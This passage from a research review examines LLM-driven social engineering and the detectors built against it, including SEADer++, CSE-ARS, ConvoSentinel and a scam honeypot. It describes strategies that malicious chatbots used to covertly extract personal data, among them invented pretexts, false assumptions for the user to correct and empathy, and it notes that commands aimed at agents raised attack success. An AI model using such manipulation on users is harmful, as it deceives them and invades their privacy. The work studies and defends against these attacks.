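Other researchers can repeat the filter test because the conversations and code are public. The WhatsApp experiment is harder to repeat. Scammers could use the agent's code, so the team shares it only with verified researchers after an ethical review.

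### Getting personal information in one sitting

Attackers can also use trust to get information rather than money, which can take minutes instead of weeks. Two experiments measured how much information people gave a chatbot when they knew it was a chatbot and had started the conversation themselves. This setting is closer to using a dishonest assistant than to being messaged by a stranger on LinkedIn, but the chatbots' ways of asking for information could work in either.

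Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, randomly assigned 502 people to one of 12 chatbots, which combined three models with four behaviors. The benign chatbots had no instructions to collect information, while the direct ones openly asked for personal details. A third type gave the user something helpful before asking, and the reciprocal type added empathy, reassurance and stories about other people's experiences. Participants knew only that the study concerned their experience with a chatbot.

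The direct and helpful chatbots collected the most personal details, with no significant difference between them. The reciprocal one collected fewer, but significantly more than the benign one. All three did much better than a web form that offered a more personalised chat in return for personal data. On the form, 24 per cent of people disclosed something, compared with more than 90 per cent of those who talked to a malicious chatbot.

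However, many of the details that the direct and helpful chatbots collected were probably false. The researchers could confirm that 40 participants gave false answers, mostly by checking the answers against the recruitment service's records. Of these participants, 33 had talked to the direct or the helpful chatbot and only four to the reciprocal one. People trusted the reciprocal chatbot about as much as the benign one and thought its questions were about equally justified. Zhan and colleagues call the reciprocal strategy the most effective. It did not collect the most information, but an attacker may prefer fewer true answers from someone who suspects nothing.

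A detector can also use the target's reaction, such as James's unease with Chasity, as evidence. Participants expressed discomfort in about a third of the conversations with the direct chatbot and a fifth of those with the helpful one. No participant reported discomfort with the reciprocal chatbot, although a few found its stories artificial. A detector that relies on the target's hesitation may therefore do worst against the attackers who get the most reliable information.

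Zhan and colleagues' chatbots asked for any information they could get, and mostly received less sensitive facts such as age, hobbies and country. In *Power of Words*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) instead had a chatbot seek a particular kind of information while it helped users with study, work or everyday tasks. The system estimated how willing and able the user was to disclose something, chose a persuasion strategy to match, and reworded replies that seemed too probing. The strategies included starting with a harmless topic, making a wrong assumption for the user to correct, mentioning what other people do, and inventing a reason for the question. The 84 participants were mostly Chinese university students, and their conversations averaged only about six turns.

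With these strategies, the chatbot obtained at least one item of the kind it wanted in 61.7 per cent of conversations. A baseline chatbot with the same hidden aim but no strategies did so in 20.2 per cent, hence the threefold increase that the paper emphasises. But the paper also gives the baseline as 32.7 per cent, and compares it with separate rates for six versions of the attack, which range from 46.2 to 73.3 per cent and average about 57. By that comparison, the strategies did not quite double the success rate. The chatbot did better with the strategies in both comparisons, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

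The chatbot could also obtain fairly sensitive details. In one conversation, a student asked for help managing time before exams and mentioned being distracted by an online game. The chatbot offered to send personalised reminders, said it needed a phone number to do so, and received one. The stated purpose was false, but the request was proportionate to it, so a detector that looked for disproportionate requests would probably not have flagged this one.

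In another conversation, the chatbot offered to connect a user's work files to a different system and asked for the login. The user refused because company policy forbade sharing passwords, and the chatbot immediately dropped the subject and went back to helping. The policy applied whether or not the offer was genuine, so the user did not have to work that out.

Zhang and colleagues did not check whether the information participants gave was true, to protect their anonymity. Participants said afterwards that it was, but the false answers in Zhan and colleagues' experiment are a reason to treat that claim with caution. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that users failed to notice the manipulation, based partly on users rating the adaptive chatbot about as highly as the baseline. But the baseline was also designed to collect the same information covertly, so the comparison cannot show how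 users would have rated the adaptive chatbot against an honest assistant.

The two experiments also differ on whether a small model, which an attacker could run cheaply and privately, is good enough. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between large and small models and infer that small ones are good enough. However, the models they varied only assessed the user and planned the approach, while GPT-4o wrote every reply. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, each model ran the whole conversation, and the largest, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, obtained significantly more information than either of the small ones. Mistral 7B often asked for personal details in the first two or three exchanges and then just answered the user's questions. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the small models that attackers can download now may not have this weakness.

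## Detectors and datasets built from human attackers

Researchers were building detectors for conversational attacks well before chatbots could carry out such attacks, so they based the detectors on human attackers. *SEADer++* (Lansley, Mouton and colleagues, 2020) traces the work back to a 2005 design for telephone systems that tried to recognise repeat callers by their voices. In 2016, Sawa and colleagues examined the words instead, using a hand-made blacklist of verb-noun pairs to find questions about private information and commands to do something unauthorised.

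DARPA, the US military's research agency, soon began to fund such work. In September 2017 it asked for proposals for bots that would stand between users and potential attackers, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA asks industry for cyber defenses* (2017). The bots were to detect attacks and draw out information about who was behind them. DARPA's programme page, *ASED*, explains that an attack always contains an "ask", the behaviour the attacker wants from the victim.

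RPI, a university in New York State, lists its PANACEA project as part of the programme. *Active Defense Against Social Engineering* (Dalton, Aghaei and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that identifies what the attacker is asking for and how they frame it, analyses writing style, and uses bots to keep the attacker talking. DARPA also funded a team building datasets of online conversations annotated for deception, according to the University of Maryland's *Project funded by DARPA (ASED)*. The programme has since ended.

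### A corpus from forums and books

Companies rarely publish conversations in which an outsider deceived their staff, so Tsinganos and Mavridis (2021), in *Building and Evaluating an Annotated Corpus for Automated Recognition*, collected dialogues from hacking forums, a scam-baiting community, messaging logs, telephone conversations and books, two of them by the former hacker Kevin Mitnick. Their corpus has 56 dialogues and 3,380 sentences.

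Some of the dialogues are fictional. In the doctoral thesis *Utilizing Deep Learning and Natural Language Processing to Recognise Chat-Based Social Engineering*, Tsinganos (2023) argues that this does no harm because real attackers also prepare a story in advance. But a real attacker's story has to work on someone who hasn't seen it beforehand, whereas the writer of a fictional dialogue also writes the target's replies.

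The researchers also added artificial variations to the corpus. For each of 200 important nouns, they added ten sentences that replaced the noun with a similar word, as "passphrases" might replace "password". If the total of 3,380 sentences includes these 2,000, as the order of steps in the thesis suggests, about three in five are near-copies of others.

Tsinganos and Mavridis divide the information attackers want into three categories. Personal information includes names and telephone numbers, IT information includes passwords and details of software or networks, and enterprise information includes departments, offices and job titles. Ai and colleagues later adapted these categories for their simulated LinkedIn conversations. The original corpus is mostly about office life, with questions such as "which computer servers does your group use".

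Two security experts, who had helped design the labelling scheme, put 4,301 of 4,500 terms in the same category. Their Cohen's kappa (the version for two annotators) was 0.93, far above the 0.63 of Ai and colleagues' annotators, but the tasks were very different. The experts only sorted terms and didn't have to decide whether a conversation was malicious, because the corpus consists of attacks.

The researchers then trained a neural network to find and sort these terms. They report an F1 of 0.86 for IT information, 0.71 for enterprise information and 0.67 for personal information. These scores are too high for the reported precision and recall. For personal information, a precision of 0.63 and a recall of 0.51 give an F1 of only 0.56. The same calculation gives 0.76 for IT information and 0.67 for enterprise information.

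### SEADer++: three scores for each dialogue

Lansley and colleagues' detector reduces a dialogue to three numbers between 0 and 1.

- The link score comes from Web of Trust, a service that rates websites. A link to a site that the service classes as harmful or questionable scores 1. Any other link scores 1 − r/100, where r is the site's reputation out of 100.
- The spelling score is 1 − e^(−0.5x), where x is the number of misspelled words. One mistake gives 0.39 and five give 0.92.
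- The intent score is 1 − e^(−0.4x). Here x counts words that express need or urgency, such as "must", plus twice the number of words from a blacklist of 48 security terms, such as "credentials". A dialogue with one word of each kind has x = 3 and scores 0.70.

A classifier then learns which combinations of scores indicate an attack. Lansley and colleagues compared a small neural network with an ensemble of three simpler classifiers that vote.

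The neural network's accuracy was 69 per cent on 147 labelled texts from earlier research, and rose to 92 per cent when the researchers added 600 harmless customer-support tweets. Most of this improvement probably came from the tweets being easy to classify. They make up 80 per cent of the larger dataset, so labelling every text harmless would be at least 80 per cent accurate, and more than 90 per cent accurate if most of the original texts were harmless too.

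Lansley and colleagues warn that accuracy is misleading on such unbalanced data. They prefer AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The ensemble had an AUC of 0.72 and the neural network 0.69. The ensemble's accuracy of 0.92 would fit an AUC calculated from yes-or-no decisions. If the researchers calculated it that way, the ensemble missed about half of the attacks.

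An attacker who uses an LLM makes few spelling mistakes, which leaves SEADer++ with two useful scores. SEADer++ cannot detect an attack in a friendly message that has no link and none of the listed words. The scores also ignore the order of messages, so it could not detect that Chasity's requests were growing.

### Yoo and Cho's assistant, and five models combined

Yoo and Cho (2022) designed a chatbot assistant to protect social network users during a conversation. It combines a sentence classifier with a phased defence. The classifier is a convolutional neural network, which moves a window of a few words along the sentence and detects patterns learned from examples. It keeps only the strongest match for each pattern, so a suspicious phrase counts wherever it occurs in the sentence. This is more flexible than a fixed blacklist, but it still classifies one sentence at a time.

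*CSE-ARS* (Tsinganos, Fouliras and colleagues, 2024) combines several models to try to capture more of the conversation. The system sits between the user and the chat server, where it can read both sides. According to Tsinganos's thesis, it has five models that each look for something that helps an attack succeed. Three are versions of BERT, an older language model that researchers can adapt to particular tasks.

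- The information model is the neural network that finds personal, IT and enterprise terms.
- The dialogue-act model (BERT) identifies what each message is meant to do, such as requesting information, in light of the conversation so far.
- The persistence model (BERT) compares the meanings of sentences to notice when someone keeps asking for the same thing in different words.
- The personality model (BERT) estimates traits that may make a person easier to deceive.
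- The persuasion model, a convolutional network like Yoo and Cho's, looks for attempts to persuade.

Each model gives a probability, and CSE-ARS adds these up with different weights:

score = 0.134 × information + 0.294 × dialogue acts + 0.201 × persistence + 0.169 × personality + 0.202 × persuasion

If Chasity's repeated request for an ID scan gets 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6 from the five models, in that order, the combined score is 0.70, which a final layer of the network turns into a prediction. Tsinganos found the weights by starting with a random set and repeatedly making small changes. The search keeps each improvement but sometimes accepts a worse set to avoid settling too early on a mediocre solution.

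Tsinganos split a version of the 2021 corpus at random into ten parts and tested the system on each part in turn. The comparison included a simple majority vote among the same five models.

| Model | Accuracy | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 0.589 | 0.601 | 0.578 |
| Dialogue acts | 0.712 | 0.604 | 0.678 |
| Persistence | 0.749 | 0.630 | 0.697 |
| Personality | 0.567 | 0.560 | 0.548 |
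| Persuasion | 0.687 | 0.653 | 0.701 |
| Majority vote | 0.753 | 0.701 | 0.649 |
| CSE-ARS | 0.799 | 0.701 | 0.743 |

CSE-ARS had the best accuracy and AUC, but its F1 was no better than the majority vote's. Four of the F1 scores, including the majority vote's, are again higher than the reported precision and recall allow. It is also uncertain whether CSE-ARS has a higher AUC than the persuasion model alone, since Tsinganos gives margins of about 0.1 on both AUCs.

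The personality model did little better than guessing. It was trained on scripts of the television comedy *Friends*, for which three annotators reached a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.21. Even a perfect personality model could not detect an attack, because the target has the same personality whether talking to an attacker or a friend. At most, it could identify who needs more protection.

The data are a more serious problem than the choice of models. Because the corpus consists of attack dialogues, the examples CSE-ARS had to classify as neutral were presumably harmless sentences from attacks. The test therefore does not measure how often the system would interrupt an ordinary chat. A random split can also put a sentence in the training data and its near-copy in the test, which would inflate the scores.

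### Real fraudsters writing to a model

A new way to collect conversations with human attackers was to have an LLM play the target. *Honeypot LLM* (Eder, 2025), a thesis at TU Wien, used GPT-4o to play Cindy Jenkins, a trusting, single 57-year-old from a small town in Ohio who was interested in making money quickly. Cindy was a honeypot, a decoy meant to attract attackers, with profiles on Facebook, Instagram and Telegram and AI-generated photographs.

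Most contact began by email, when Cindy answered scam messages listed in a public database. On social media she had to wait for fraudsters to write first. To attract them, Eder had her follow accounts that impersonated celebrities, on the assumption that scammers ran them. The software waited between 3 and 30 minutes before replying on Instagram or Telegram, and longer by email. It never sent two messages in a row, so a fraudster could end the exchange by not answering.

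The Scam Conversation Corpus contains 903 conversations with 13,801 messages, which Eder collected from October 2024 to February 2025. Of these conversations, 368 had at most two messages, and the other 535 had a median length of 15. They took place over email (869), Instagram (35) and Telegram (20). These counts add up to more than 903 because 20 conversations moved between services.

The Instagram conversations are few, but they show real scammers building trust. Only one of the 35 fraudsters began with the scheme, telling Cindy that she had won $70,000. All the others made small talk and tried to establish a connection before they asked for gift cards, or for photos or videos to prove that she was real. Eder does not report how many messages came before the first request.

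Fraudsters who used email typically wanted bank details, payments or completed forms. Most conversations ended when the fraudsters realised that Cindy's bank details were wrong or grew tired of waiting for money and paperwork. Fraudsters sent files, such as fake company passes and bank documents, in 43 per cent of the 535 longer conversations. Some introduced a second character, such as a lawyer writing from another address.

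An LLM that plays an attacker has no money at stake, and it forges documents or changes services only if its instructions and software provide for that. Eder's fraudsters forged documents and changed services for their own reasons, and gave up when the work stopped paying. Their malicious intent also didn't depend on a prompt, unlike that of the attackers in the simulated LinkedIn conversations.

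### A detection test on email

Eder then tested whether simple classifiers could recognise the fraudsters' side of the conversations. The test used only the email conversations and compared them with ScamBait, an older collection in which human volunteers wasted scammers' time by email. For harmless examples, Eder combined 17,199 email threads from the energy company Enron with 113,576 conversations written by an LLM.

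The best classifier trained on Eder's corpus used word counts and combined many small decision trees. On new conversations from that corpus, it had a precision of 0.99, a recall of 0.90 and an F1 of 0.94, and its F1 on ScamBait was also 0.94. The same type of classifier trained on ScamBait scored 0.99 on ScamBait data but only 0.71 on Eder's corpus. Eder suggests that it had learned polite phrases typical of exchanges with human scam-baiters. Length may also matter, since the median conversation has 37 messages in ScamBait but only 5 in Eder's corpus.

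The test set had about 86 harmless conversations for every scam, which is more realistic than an even split. This imbalance makes accuracy a poor measure. One classifier found fewer than 10 per cent of the scams and still had an accuracy of 98.9 per cent.

But the harmless conversations were probably too easy to tell apart from the scams. The words that most influenced the best classifier included "beneficiary", "payment" and "bitcoin", which are much more common in fraud than in ordinary office email. Genuine messages from banks or solicitors would be a harder test. Many of these words appear only once the scammer has begun to discuss money, so high scores on whole conversations don't show that the classifier could warn someone before then.

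The corpus has other gaps because Cindy was an AI model. She could not make a payment, join a video call or send a photo, which Eder says excluded scams that depend on a deep relationship. She also sometimes asked for an email address while already corresponding by email. Her replies do not reliably show how real targets hesitate or object, and some of the fraudsters' messages may be responses to her odd behaviour.

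The fraudsters were also unrepresentative. Those who wrote by email had sent messages that someone had already recognised as scams, and those on Instagram had chosen to approach an unusually inviting profile, so the sample may have missed more careful attackers. Some of the fraudsters may also have used an LLM, as the insiders interviewed by Gressel and colleagues did daily, so a "human attacker" may not have written every word.

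Cindy also had no real friends or colleagues, so her accounts contained no ordinary conversations for comparison. Eder used office email instead, much as Lansley and colleagues had used customer-support tweets. A detector on Instagram would have to distinguish a scammer's small talk from a harmless stranger's, but neither dataset contains private chats between harmless strangers.

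## Detecting simulated attacks on LinkedIn (SEConvo and ConvoSentinel)

SEConvo, the dataset that includes Laura and Chasity, does contain conversations between harmless strangers, but GPT-4-Turbo wrote all of them. Ai and colleagues used the model to generate 1,400 conversations in which one person approaches another on LinkedIn, half with malicious intent and half without. They believe SEConvo is the first dataset of realistic social engineering scenarios generated entirely by LLMs. Their detector, ConvoSentinel, finds requests for sensitive information, judges each one in context and then assesses the whole conversation.

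DARPA funded the work through a programme on synthetic and manipulated media, according to a 2024 post by Kitware, a software company that took part (*Defending Against Chat-Based Disinformation Threats*). Ai and colleagues first released the paper in June 2024. The models they tested as detectors, GPT-4-Turbo and Llama2-7B, date from 2023, so the scores are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

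### Four pretexts, two ways of writing

The person who makes contact presents themselves as an academic collaborator (360 conversations), a research funder (280), a journalist (380) or a recruiter (380). In the malicious half of the conversations, they are only pretending to hold that role. The sensitive information they ask for falls into three categories. Personal information includes dates of birth, addresses and answers to security questions. Workplace information covers colleagues, teams and the organisation itself, and confidential research information covers unpublished projects and research subjects.

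One LLM wrote both sides of 840 of the conversations, which have 7 to 20 messages each, most often 11. For the other 560, two LLMs played the two parties and exchanged 11 messages. Because 11 is an odd number, the party who makes contact sends both the first and last messages, so a conversation can end with a request that the target never answers.

An LLM that writes both sides of a conversation has access to the attacker's goal when it writes the target's replies. In *Is this the real life?*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B act out 90 social situations in which each character had a private goal, such as buying a chair for less than the asking price. Characters came significantly closer to their goals when one model wrote the whole scene than when two models each had access only to their own character's goal. Human readers also found the single model's dialogue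 more natural. In the haggling scenes, characters written by a single model always reached a deal, whereas those played by separate models tended to walk away when a deal looked unlikely. If GPT-4-Turbo has the same bias, the targets in three in five SEConvo conversations may be too cooperative.

The attackers also make their requests early. An annotator reviewed 400 of the conversations and found at least one request for sensitive information in 80 per cent of them. The first request usually came in the second message from the person who made contact, just after the greeting. Only one of the 35 fraudsters who wrote to Eder's decoy on Instagram was that direct. SEConvo can therefore test whether a detector recognises a malicious request, but it contains very little trust-building to detect.

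It does test the detector on harmless requests. Annotators judged 215 of the 400 conversations malicious and 185 benign. Even if every malicious conversation contained a request for sensitive information, at least 105 of the benign ones must have contained one too. A detector that flagged every such request would raise a false alarm in more than half of the benign conversations.

### What the annotators could tell

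Three annotators read each of the 400 conversations, decided whether it was malicious and rated how ambiguous it was. Their agreement was moderate overall (kappa 0.63) but much higher (0.89) on the 47.7 per cent of conversations that none of them found ambiguous. In another 38 per cent, at least one annotator found the intent slightly unclear, and in 14.2 per cent at least one found it very difficult to determine.

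The majority's labels matched the instructions given to GPT-4-Turbo with a macro F1 of 0.91. This supports Ai and colleagues' conclusion that LLMs can easily be made to write social engineering attacks, but it also implies that the labels differed from the instructions for roughly 35 of the 400 conversations. The match was slightly better when two LLMs wrote the conversation (0.94) than when one did (0.90), so having one LLM write both sides with access to the attacker's intent didn't make that intent more obvious to readers.

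The labels on the 360 test conversations come from annotators' judgments, not from the attackers' instructions. A detector that labeled every conversation according to those instructions would therefore score only about 0.91. The average annotator would score about the same, because on roughly a quarter of the conversations, one of the three disagreed with the other two. These figures are a better benchmark for a detector than a perfect score of 1.

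Some of the labels are open to dispute. In one of the paper's examples of a benign conversation, a journalist, Lea, asks a project manager for his employee ID and then for a photo of his work ID card, which she calls "just a formality". He agrees to send it. Ai and colleagues consider this reasonable for verifying a source, but a security officer might well want a warning, and the test would count that warning as a mistake.

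### Targets with instructions to be gullible

Ai and colleagues also used GPT-4-Turbo to judge how often LLMs playing targets gave away sensitive information in malicious conversations with another LLM. Targets that gave it willingly counted as deceived, and those that hesitated first counted as partially deceived. Only 8.8 per cent of targets refused in the unambiguous attacks, and 10.5 per cent refused in the moderately ambiguous ones. Offers of research funding deceived targets most easily, while targets were most careful with journalists.

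The paper concludes that "naive LLMs are highly vulnerable", but the targets were playing a role. Ai and colleagues describe it as a typical person with no training in spotting such attacks, and their prompt told targets to be "too gullible", which over 90 per cent of them were. The sample was also small. The annotated set has only 80 malicious conversations between two LLMs, so the 8.8 per cent can represent at most seven targets.

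Instructions make a large difference to newer models too. In *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026), an LLM attacker tried to get money or sensitive information from AI agents that managed a user's accounts. On the Chinese-language tasks, attacks succeeded 16.9 per cent of the time against GPT-6 and 84.3 per cent against the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Adding safety instructions cut the success rate against GPT-5.4 from 18.1 to 0.6 per cent (one success in 160 tasks). Even with those instructions, the rate was 45 per cent when the attacker's messages also contained commands aimed at the model. These agents were protecting an account rather than imitating a person, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable. But how an LLM behaves as a target clearly depends on its developer's instructions, and neither experiment measures how often people would be deceived.

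### How ConvoSentinel reaches a verdict

In one of the paper's examples of a malicious conversation, Joseph, supposedly a journalist, writes to Deon, an AI software developer. Joseph asks about Deon's motivation, then about his algorithms and whether he handles sensitive user data. In his third message, Joseph asks how Deon's team keeps data secure and invites "examples or anecdotes". ConvoSentinel processes a message like this in five steps.

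1. **Find the request.** Flan-T5-Large, a fairly small language model that the researchers trained further on labelled messages, decides whether the message requests sensitive information and names the kind.
2. **Add the context.** ConvoSentinel joins the flagged message to those just before it, up to three exchanges or six messages in all. Joseph's third message is the fifth in the conversation, so this snippet contains everything so far.
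3. **Retrieve similar snippets.** Another model turns the snippet into a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A search then finds the three closest matches in a database of labelled snippets.
4. **Judge the intent.** Llama2-7B reads the three matches with their labels, followed by the new snippet, and answers "malicious" or "benign".
5. **Judge the conversation.** GPT-4-Turbo or Llama2-7B reads the entire conversation, together with a note of the requests and the apparent intent behind each, and gives the verdict.

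The division of labour is sensible because most messages need only a check that takes little compute, and developers can replace any of the models without rebuilding the rest. The further training also helped. Flan-T5-Large reached a macro F1 of 0.89 at finding requests, compared with 0.78 for GPT-4-Turbo and 0.75 for Llama2-7B without examples. Part of that lead may come from the wording of the task, because GPT-4-Turbo and Llama2-7B were prompted to look for requests for "Personally Identifiable Information", while the annotators had also marked requests for workplace and research information. The two larger models were better at naming the kind of information requested.

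Retrieval is meant to help Llama2-7B interpret a snippet by supplying similar ones with their labels. If a recruiter asks for a date of birth, for example, it brings up snippets in which other recruiters asked for one. Each snippet inherits the label of its whole conversation instead of being labelled individually. A polite request for someone's full name is therefore labelled malicious if the same person later demands a password, while an almost identical request from an honest recruiter is labelled benign. The retrieved labels can't help Llama2-7B tell such snippets apart, and may mislead it.

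The database is also small, with material from 40 training conversations, an average of ten per pretext. It is close to the test data because GPT-4-Turbo wrote both sets of conversations from the same kinds of instructions. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that retrieval depends on how well the database represents real attacks. If a scammer used an unfamiliar pretext, the system would still retrieve three matches, but they might have little to do with the scam.

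Users would probably want to know why the system flagged a conversation. To explain the verdicts, the researchers gave GPT-4-Turbo the conversation, the verdict and the kinds of information requested, and asked which features led to the verdict. It listed plausible ones, such as flattery and urgency for malicious conversations and secure data handling for benign ones. Ai and colleagues point out that these may not be the real reasons. A model given a wrong verdict could justify it just as plausibly.

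### A simpler rule for combining the judgements

Ai and colleagues also tried replacing the final model with a calculation. If ConvoSentinel flags f messages as requests and judges m of them malicious, the rule labels the conversation malicious when

m / f > 0.2

Suppose a recruiter makes five requests. If Llama2-7B classifies two of them as malicious, the share is 0.4, and the rule labels the conversation malicious. If it classifies only one as malicious, the share is exactly 0.2, which is too low for the rule to apply that label.

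The threshold rarely matters in conversations this short. The person who makes contact sends six of the 11 messages, so f can't exceed six. With four requests or fewer, a single malicious one gives a share of at least 0.25, which is enough to flag the conversation. The rule therefore flags any conversation with a request that looks malicious, unless there are five or six requests and only one looks malicious. In a chat of several hundred messages, a few malicious requests could fall below the same threshold because dozens of harmless ones would lower their share.

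The rule scored a macro F1 of 0.75, slightly better than the full pipeline with Llama2-7B as the final model (0.73) and equal to GPT-4-Turbo when given the conversation but no examples. A platform could run Flan-T5-Large and Llama2-7B on its own computers, so this may be the paper's most useful result for anyone who has to check many private messages at low cost.

The researchers chose the threshold of 0.2 by grid search, which means trying a range of values and keeping the best, but they don't say which data they used. If they used the test conversations, the 0.75 is somewhat too high, because the threshold was fitted to the same conversations used to measure it. If they used the 40 training conversations, which also fill the database, each snippet's closest match would be itself, with the correct label attached, unless the researchers excluded it. The possible inflation is limited, because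 f and m can take so few values that many thresholds give identical results. Testing new conversations with a threshold fixed in advance would show whether the 0.75 is inflated.

### Three gains and one loss

With GPT-4-Turbo as the final model, ConvoSentinel had an overall macro F1 of 0.80, compared with 0.78 for GPT-4-Turbo on its own with two labelled conversations in its prompt. With Llama2-7B, the corresponding scores were 0.73 and 0.67. Ai and colleagues report these gains as 2.5 and 9 per cent, which are relative increases in macro F1. Kitware repeats the 2.5 per cent as an increase in accuracy. It also describes the system as working "without the need for example-based training", although Flan-T5-Large was trained on labelled examples and Llama2-7B receives three more with every snippet.

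The results for each pretext are more revealing than the overall score.

| Macro F1 | GPT-4-Turbo, no examples | GPT-4-Turbo, two examples | ConvoSentinel with GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic collaboration | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Academic funding | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Journalism | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Recruitment | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Overall | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

ConvoSentinel did better than GPT-4-Turbo with two examples on three pretexts, which Ai and colleagues take as a sign of "superior generalization". On recruitment, it scored 0.75 and GPT-4-Turbo scored 0.89. Each system's four scores average 0.78. This doesn't contradict the overall figures, because F1 scores for parts of a test don't have to average to the score for the whole. The test also doesn't measure generalisation to new situations, because the training conversations were a random sample of the same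 dataset. To measure that, the researchers would have to leave one pretext out of the training data and test the system on it.

ConvoSentinel's last step gives GPT-4-Turbo the note on requests but no example conversations. In that setup, it scored 0.75 on recruitment, compared with 0.88 for GPT-4-Turbo without the note. This drop matters for a service like LinkedIn, where recruitment is a common reason to contact someone. Ai and colleagues don't explain it. Llama2-7B, which scored just 0.37 on recruitment without examples, may mark too many ordinary background checks as malicious, and GPT-4-Turbo may then give the note more weight than the conversation. If so, a stronger model for judging intent might remove the problem.

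Journalism was hard for every version. The prompts may again be partly responsible, since they define a malicious conversation as an attempt to obtain *personal* information. In the paper's example of a malicious journalist, Nick requests hardly any personal information. He wants details of a company's energy projects and a screenshot of its software, and he encourages an employee to talk before the public relations team has approved anything.

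### Whether a gap of 0.02 means anything

A different sample of 360 conversations would have given somewhat different scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out how to estimate the likely variation. For a test with n questions and a share p of correct answers, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Macro F1 should be close to accuracy here because the test has nearly equal numbers of malicious and benign conversations. Treating the scores as accuracies with n = 360, the standard error is about 0.021 for a score of 0.80 and 0.022 for 0.78. The standard error of the difference is √(0.021² + 0.022²), or 0.030, which gives a 95 per cent margin of 1.96 × 0.030, or about 0.06. ConvoSentinel's lead of 0.02 is about a third of that margin.

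This calculation treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of conversations. Both systems classified the same ones, and for such cases Miller recommends comparing the results conversation by conversation, which usually gives a smaller margin of error. Even then, the lead is unlikely to be statistically significant. A gap of 0.02 is about seven conversations, and by McNemar's test, seven more correct answers would be significant only if the two systems disagreed on no more than nine of the 360 conversations. The drop on recruitment shows that they disagreed on more than nine. If recruitment has the same share of the test set as of the whole dataset, it accounts for about 98 conversations, and a drop of 0.14 means ConvoSentinel got around a dozen wrong that GPT-4-Turbo got right.

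By the same approximation, the margin for recruitment alone is about 0.11, so the evidence for the loss there is stronger than the evidence for the overall gain. With Llama2-7B, the overall gain of 0.06 is slightly smaller than the margin of 0.07, and a paired comparison might well confirm it.

A model can also give different answers when it is run twice on the same conversation. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) shows that researchers can detect much smaller differences if they pair the results and average several answers to each question. For ConvoSentinel, this would cost far less than writing and annotating thousands of new conversations.

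### What the pipeline saves

The stronger argument for ConvoSentinel is its lower cost. Over the whole test, its prompts contained 318,000 tokens (the short pieces of text by which AI companies charge), 61.5 per cent fewer than the 826,000 for GPT-4-Turbo with two examples. Its overall score was at least as good.

The token count appears to cover only the final step. It works out at about 880 tokens per conversation, compared with 2,290 for a prompt that contains three conversations (two examples and the one to classify). So 880 tokens are enough for one conversation and a short note, but not for the several snippets that Llama2-7B has to process for every request. This saves money if GPT-4-Turbo is the main expense and the smaller models are cheap to run. The count doesn't measure total computing, which could be higher.

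GPT-4-Turbo without examples scored 0.75 overall and would use slightly fewer tokens than ConvoSentinel. Choosing ConvoSentinel instead would raise the overall score by 0.05, but it would add the cost of the smaller models and reduce accuracy on recruiters.

### How early is early?

Ai and colleagues also tested the detectors on the openings of conversations. After five messages, ConvoSentinel had an F1 of 0.74, both overall and for the malicious class. Its overall score was 7.5 per cent higher than that of GPT-4-Turbo with two examples (about 0.69), a larger lead than at the end of conversations. Llama2-7B with two examples scored about 0.67. A detector that flagged every conversation would score 0.69 for the malicious class, so ConvoSentinel's 0.74 is a modest improvement on that baseline. The comparison between systems is more encouraging, because retrieved snippets seem to help most when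 there is little conversation to analyse.

Joseph's conversation with Deon illustrates the benefit. ConvoSentinel flagged it at the fifth message, when Joseph asked about data security. A warning then would have reached Deon before he described his team's encryption and access controls and told Joseph about a past security incident. According to the paper, GPT-4-Turbo with two examples flagged the conversation only at the ninth message, "when the attacker directly requests documentation". In the printed conversation, Joseph asks for audit documents in the seventh message, so either GPT-4-Turbo was two messages late or the paper's count is wrong. This is a single example, which the researchers picked to show their system at its best.

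An attack may be well under way after five messages. The attacker usually makes the first request in their second message, which is the third of the conversation. By the fifth, the target has had a chance to reply and may already have given something away, as James did with his phone number. A detector that recognises the attack at that point still gets full credit in the test. In *Beyond Detection*, Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026) mark the message in each scam that first asks for the harmful action and check whether the detector intervened before it. An F1 score after a fixed number of messages can't measure this, since one attacker may have asked twice by then and another not at all.

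### Attacks that never ask for information

Everything ConvoSentinel adds to an ordinary LLM depends on Flan-T5-Large flagging a request. If it flags none, ConvoSentinel has no snippet to compare and no intent to judge. The simple rule then has nothing to divide and would presumably treat the conversation as harmless. In the full pipeline, the final model still reads the conversation, but with an empty note, so it should do about as well as GPT-4-Turbo without examples.

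Some attacks don't need such a request. The dating-app personas, for example, only had to keep people writing. Others leave the request for a later conversation. About a fifth of the annotated SEConvo conversations contain no request, but Ai and colleagues don't report how many of these were malicious or give separate scores for them.

The ConvoSentinel paper lists attackers who "establish trust before gathering sensitive information" as a subject for future work. Kumarage and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, later tested a slightly updated ConvoSentinel on simulated attacks, including some of this kind. Its best overall F1 was 0.64.

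## Detecting attacks that only build trust (SE-VSim and SE-OmniGuard)

Kumarage and colleagues built a simulator, SE-VSim, to study attacks that win trust without immediately obtaining information. They also built a detector, SE-OmniGuard, that considers the attacker's tactics and the target's personality. It classified 81.3 per cent of their simulated conversations correctly, compared with 68.0 per cent for ConvoSentinel.

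### A target with a personality

In SE-VSim, two LLM agents exchange LinkedIn messages. The attacker agent poses as a research funder, a journalist or a recruiter. Its hidden goal is to obtain personal details, sensitive financial information or intellectual property such as patents. It is prompted to be "highly aggressive and stealthy" and to steal as much information as possible.

The target agent receives only a name and a short character sketch. The sketches use the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits in psychology: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each sketch sets one trait high or low, which gives ten characters. The highly agreeable target, for example, is "deeply empathetic and always willing to help others". Kumarage and colleagues express the target's reply in the same form as the attacker's:

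V(i) = H(C(i − 1), P)

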